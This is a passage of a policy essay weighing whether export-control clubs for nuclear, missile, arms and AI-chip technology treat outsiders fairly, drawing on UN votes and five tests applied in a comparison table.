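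The complaint is stronger for enrichment and reprocessing plants. The treaty doesn't require a country to accept an Additional Protocol, but the group's 2011 criteria normally do. A country can therefore comply fully with the treaty and still be unable to buy an enrichment plant. The members have a good safety reason for this, but they set the criteria for non-members without consulting them.

Opening the clubs to every state would give outsiders a vote but make consensus nearly impossible. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, 48 members would all agree 38 per cent of the time, but the 193 members of the United Nations would all agree only about 2 per cent of the time. A universal body would have to decide by majority vote, and suppliers might refuse to carry out decisions they had opposed.

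### Four resolutions at the United Nations

China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote and resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. The UN General Assembly (2022) adopted a second resolution with the same title the following December.

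The third passed on 2 December 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. Compared with 2021, there were 27 more votes in favour, 8 fewer abstentions and 19 fewer absences, but the same number of votes against. China had gained support among countries that had previously abstained or been absent.

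The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) urges governments not to keep restrictions that are incompatible with their obligations and encourages them to discuss possible guiding principles. Its sharpest paragraph expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and about attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. This paragraph received 92 votes in a separate vote, so at least 13 countries that supported the whole resolution did not support this criticism.

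The 2024 resolution also sets out a broader right than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the fullest possible exchange only to its own parties and only for nuclear energy. The resolution gives the right to "all States" and covers equipment, materials and technology for any peaceful use. India, Israel and Pakistan would therefore have the right without joining the treaty, and it would cover AI chips.

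The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) presents the resolutions as a balanced way to advance both non-proliferation and peaceful uses, with a stronger role for the UN. Many governments have instead read them as an attack on the supplier clubs, according to SIPRI. New Zealand voted against the 2024 draft, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's statement explaining the vote, *United Nations General Assembly*, says the text would undermine efforts to stop the spread of weapons and sensitive technologies. New Zealand has no nuclear weapons and resisted India's waiver in 2008, so it was not defending a privilege of its own.

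The resolution's sponsors are poorly placed to argue for equality. China, Russia and Belarus belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and could block any restriction they thought undue. China and Russia are also exempt from its safeguards condition, and China has used controls on rare earths against other countries. The complaint could still be valid, and most of the countries that voted for the resolution have no such power. India's position has shifted. In 2024 it joined the United States and the United Kingdom in asking for votes, which countries often do to stop a text from passing by consensus.

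A committee of the Assembly approved a fourth resolution on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. A Chinese spokeswoman quoted by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, said it urged governments to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their own obligations. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it had passed with a large vote, but he gave no figures. The dispute began over reactors, but Guo connected the resolution to artificial intelligence and the growing technological gap between rich and poor countries, and criticised the building of a "sci-tech iron curtain".

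### Do security rules protect market share?

Critics also call the clubs cartels. An ordinary cartel restricts supply to sell at a higher price. When a supplier club refuses a buyer, its members usually lose the sale. The no-undercut rule discourages one member from profiting when another turns down an order, but it does not raise prices.

The charge fits better where refusing to sell a country one thing keeps it as a customer for another. A country that cannot buy an enrichment plant has to keep buying enriched fuel from the few countries that have one. American lawmakers recognised this problem early. A policy declaration reprinted in the U.S. Code (1995) calls the spread of nuclear explosives "a grave threat" and also commits the United States to seek international arrangements for fuel supply. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply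 fails. The reserve makes the refusal easier to defend, although the buyer still does not get an industry of its own.

With chips, one has to separate the interests of companies from those of countries. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), so officials are unlikely to have designed it to increase those companies' sales. But the rule did aim to preserve an American lead in AI, and officials can sacrifice one company's sales to keep an industry at home.

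The United States Studies Centre describes a related worry about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have the money and energy to attract the largest data centres. One concern was that secrets or chips might leak from there to China. The other was that the Gulf states might compete with the United States, a commercial risk even if nothing leaks.

The November 2026 rule is more open to the charge because, in the five listed countries, it exempts American-owned buyers from the licence their local competitors need, regardless of either company's security record.

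### The case for treating countries differently

The strongest defence of the clubs is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges suppliers to refuse some sales, including nuclear equipment for a non-nuclear-weapon state that will not accept safeguards on it. To comply, a government must treat buyers that accept safeguards differently from those that do not.

This duty is narrower than the clubs' rules. The treaty requires safeguards on what the buyer imports, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for them on all the buyer's nuclear activities. No treaty forbids the sale of missiles as such. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to have export controls, including on missiles, but it has not specified which exports states should refuse. States have no comparable duty to withhold AI chips.

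Another defence does not depend on whether the present holders deserve their position. More nuclear-armed states mean more chances for a weapon to go off by accident, in a war or in a thief's hands. Suppose each such state has a 0.1 per cent chance every year of causing one of these events, independently of the others. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one event is:

- about 36 per cent with nine nuclear-armed states, the present number;
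- about 63 per cent with twenty;
- about 22 per cent with five.

The 0.1 per cent figure is only an illustration. Someone who trusts deterrence, as Jaswant Singh did, would say that war becomes less likely when more countries can retaliate. But if the risk does grow with the number of nuclear powers, a country can reasonably object to a twentieth even if the first nine have behaved badly.

But the same arithmetic is also a reason to reduce the number of nuclear-armed states from nine. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and Jaswant Singh pointed out that in 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously found an obligation to bring such talks to a conclusion. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty can use this argument against newcomers only if they accept that it applies to them too. They have been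 reluctant to do so, as American law shows. The U.S. Code's *Export policies relating to peaceful nuclear activities and international nuclear trade* (1978) seeks international inspection and adequate physical security for nuclear activities in every nation, but says nothing in the section requires "international control or supervision of any United States military activities".

Defenders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can add that 43 of its 48 members have themselves given up nuclear weapons, which answers the claim that the group is merely a club of nuclear powers. This argument is less convincing to Jaswant Singh, because many of the 43 rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. It barely applies to the missile regime, because members can build at home whatever they refuse to sell.

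Finally, no country is obliged to sell another its most advanced machines, and a government that fears misuse does not have to prove its case to the buyer. World trade law only partly supports this freedom to choose buyers. It generally forbids governments to restrict exports, with exceptions for nuclear materials, for arms and other military supplies, and for wartime or other emergencies. Reactor fuel clearly falls under the nuclear exception, while chips for a civilian data centre would have to qualify under the emergency exception.

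The seller's freedom to refuse is also a weaker justification when all the sellers agree, because a buyer who can't go elsewhere has a better claim to an explanation. And that freedom cannot by itself justify the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington restricts what a Taiwanese company sells to a Chinese one. The United States can argue that the factory uses American technology, but it does not own the chips.

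### Are chips like nuclear material?

Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that the Biden administration had come to see AI applications "as sensitive as nuclear weapons". The United States Studies Centre, which quotes him, reads the comparison as being about what AI makes possible, not its destructive power.

A uranium enrichment plant and a cluster for training large AI models are similar in some ways. Both need equipment that few companies can make, both are big enough to be hard to hide, and both produce something their owners could use to do great harm. The AI Diffusion Rule also had a rough equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 20 per cent limit on enrichment. Approved data-centre owners promised not to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations outside top-tier countries without permission.

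However, chips are general-purpose goods, so refusing them to a harmless buyer does much more damage than refusing weapons-grade uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, so a country without weapons-grade uranium loses almost nothing in civilian use. A country short of AI chips has less computing power for its hospitals, banks, universities and software companies. Harmless buyers of chips are also harder to identify, because inspectors can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, but a chip keeps no lasting record of what its owner computed.

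The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff date is arbitrary, but it is public, it applies to everyone, and nearly every country has accepted it. No treaty similarly divides the holders of AI chips from everyone else. The US government alone set the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, and it could move a country from one tier to another without asking that country.

The buyers also received different things in return. Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states were promised help with civil nuclear power and eventual disarmament by the five, who have kept the disarmament promise poorly. They also benefited from each other's restraint, since Brazil is safer without a bomb if Argentina has none. A limit on Indonesia's chips does little for Malaysia, which might prefer that both countries had more. The United States offered the middle tier no end date for the limits and accepted no limit on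 clusters at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security meant to keep approved foreign companies about a year behind the frontier, so their inequality was part of the design rather than a temporary step toward a shared goal.

The nuclear comparison therefore gives some support to watching the very largest clusters closely, but much less to rationing the chips that ordinary businesses use.

### Five tests of an unequal rule

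An unequal rule is easier to defend if the people it disadvantages could accept its reasons. Five questions help to check this:

- Is the exemption tied to risk? If a favoured country is as likely to misuse the item as an excluded one, the rule protects something other than safety.
- Does the exempt party accept any limit itself? A country that restrains its own use of a technology has a better claim to ask for restraint.
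- Can outsiders qualify by known criteria? A government can work towards a published standard, but not towards someone else's private judgement.
- Do outsiders have a voice? Those who live under a rule often know about harms that its authors have missed.
- Does the privilege expire? An advantage that made sense in 1968 or 2025 may later survive only because its holders like it.

In the table, the advantage judged for the nuclear club is the five nuclear-weapon states' exemption from safeguards. The missile regime and Wassenaar have no such exemption, so the advantages judged in their columns are those that members have in practice. For the AI Diffusion Rule, the advantage is top-tier status. For the November 2026 rule, it is exemption from the country-based licence requirement, including the exclusion for American-owned buyers.

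| Test | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile regime | Wassenaar | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it tied to risk? | Partly. The five already have weapons, so inspectors would find no secret bomb programme, but a 1967 date does not measure present risk. | No. Members can build large missiles at home however dangerous their own plans are. | No. Members report arms transfers to outsiders but not to each other, even though Russia is a member. | Partly. BIS considered controls on diversion, but also political alignment and the American lead. | Partly. Officials cited diversion in five countries, but they spared American-owned buyers there because of their nationality. |
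| Does the exempt party accept a limit? | Yes, a weak one. The five may not give weapons to anyone and must negotiate on disarmament, but they have no deadline. | Partly. Members restrict sales to each other as well as to outsiders, but not their own arsenals. | Partly. Members control listed exports, but each makes its own final decision on a sale. | No. American companies had limits abroad, but nobody had one in the United States. | Partly. American-owned buyers must file monthly reports. |
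| Can outsiders qualify? | Partly. A country with full-scope safeguards can buy reactors, but no country can now meet the 1967 date. | No. Any state can follow the guidelines, but existing members decide who joins, and China's application stalled. | No. Montenegro says it meets every condition, yet Russia can keep it out. | Partly. Companies could meet published security standards, but countries had no stated way to move up. | No. Officials have not said how much diversion puts a country on the list. |
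| Do they have a voice? | Partly. The treaty's parties endorsed full-scope safeguards in 1995, but only members vote on the guidelines. | No. Adherents apply the rules without a vote. | No. Many outsiders copy the control list, but only members can change it. | Partly. Outsiders could comment, but only after BIS had issued the rule. | Partly. Outsiders can comment and negotiate, but the rule took effect first. |
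| Does it expire? | No. The 1967 date is permanent, and the treaty has had no end date since 1995. | No. Neither membership nor the guidelines have an end date. | No. Members remove outdated items, but their own seats do not lapse. | Partly. The country allocations ran only to 2027, but the tiers had no end date. | No. The advantage lasts until officials change the rule. |

The only outright yes on these tests is for a duty that the five nuclear powers have not fulfilled. Some of the rules are still worse than others, because the tests matter more for some technologies. Few people would want a country to have an enrichment plant merely because it had no vote on the criteria. There is less excuse for denying outsiders a hearing or a way to qualify when a rule delays ordinary purchases by ordinary companies.

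The tests can also conflict. A rule that follows risk closely has to change when smugglers move, so officials will want discretion, which makes the criteria harder to know. The AI Diffusion Rule published exact numbers but applied the same ones to Iceland and India. Its replacement targets countries where officials see a particular problem, but no government can calculate where it stands. Giving outsiders a full vote would also have drawbacks, because they could block decisions, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

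It is difficult to put an expiry date on nuclear weapons rules. If the parties had let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse in 1995, the five recognised nuclear states would have lost that status, but every other party would have been freed from its duty not to build a bomb. The parties could instead have set an end date for the five's privileges alone, but the five were unlikely to agree. Chip rules could expire without this problem. A limit on a particular level of performance could end after a few years unless officials gave fresh reasons to keep it, much as the US government repeatedly raised its limits on computers as they became ordinary.

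Rules that apply equally to everyone attract more support. Reaching Critical Will records that in 2024 the General Assembly backed a resolution on the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles by 172 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. The code is voluntary, so governments give up little by supporting it. Even so, only two opposed it, while 53 opposed China's resolution that year and 105 backed that resolution's complaint about unequal access.

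The lack of known criteria in the November 2026 rule would be among the easiest failures in the table to correct. The research organisations RAND and the Carnegie Endowment had already proposed open procedures for countries to move up under the old tiers, according to the United States Studies Centre. BIS could likewise state what enforcement record would get a country removed from its list of five. Malaysia required permits for re-exporting American chips but was listed anyway, and its government still cannot tell what else it should have done. Meanwhile, its companies must wait for licences, which took BIS an average of 38 days to process in 2023.
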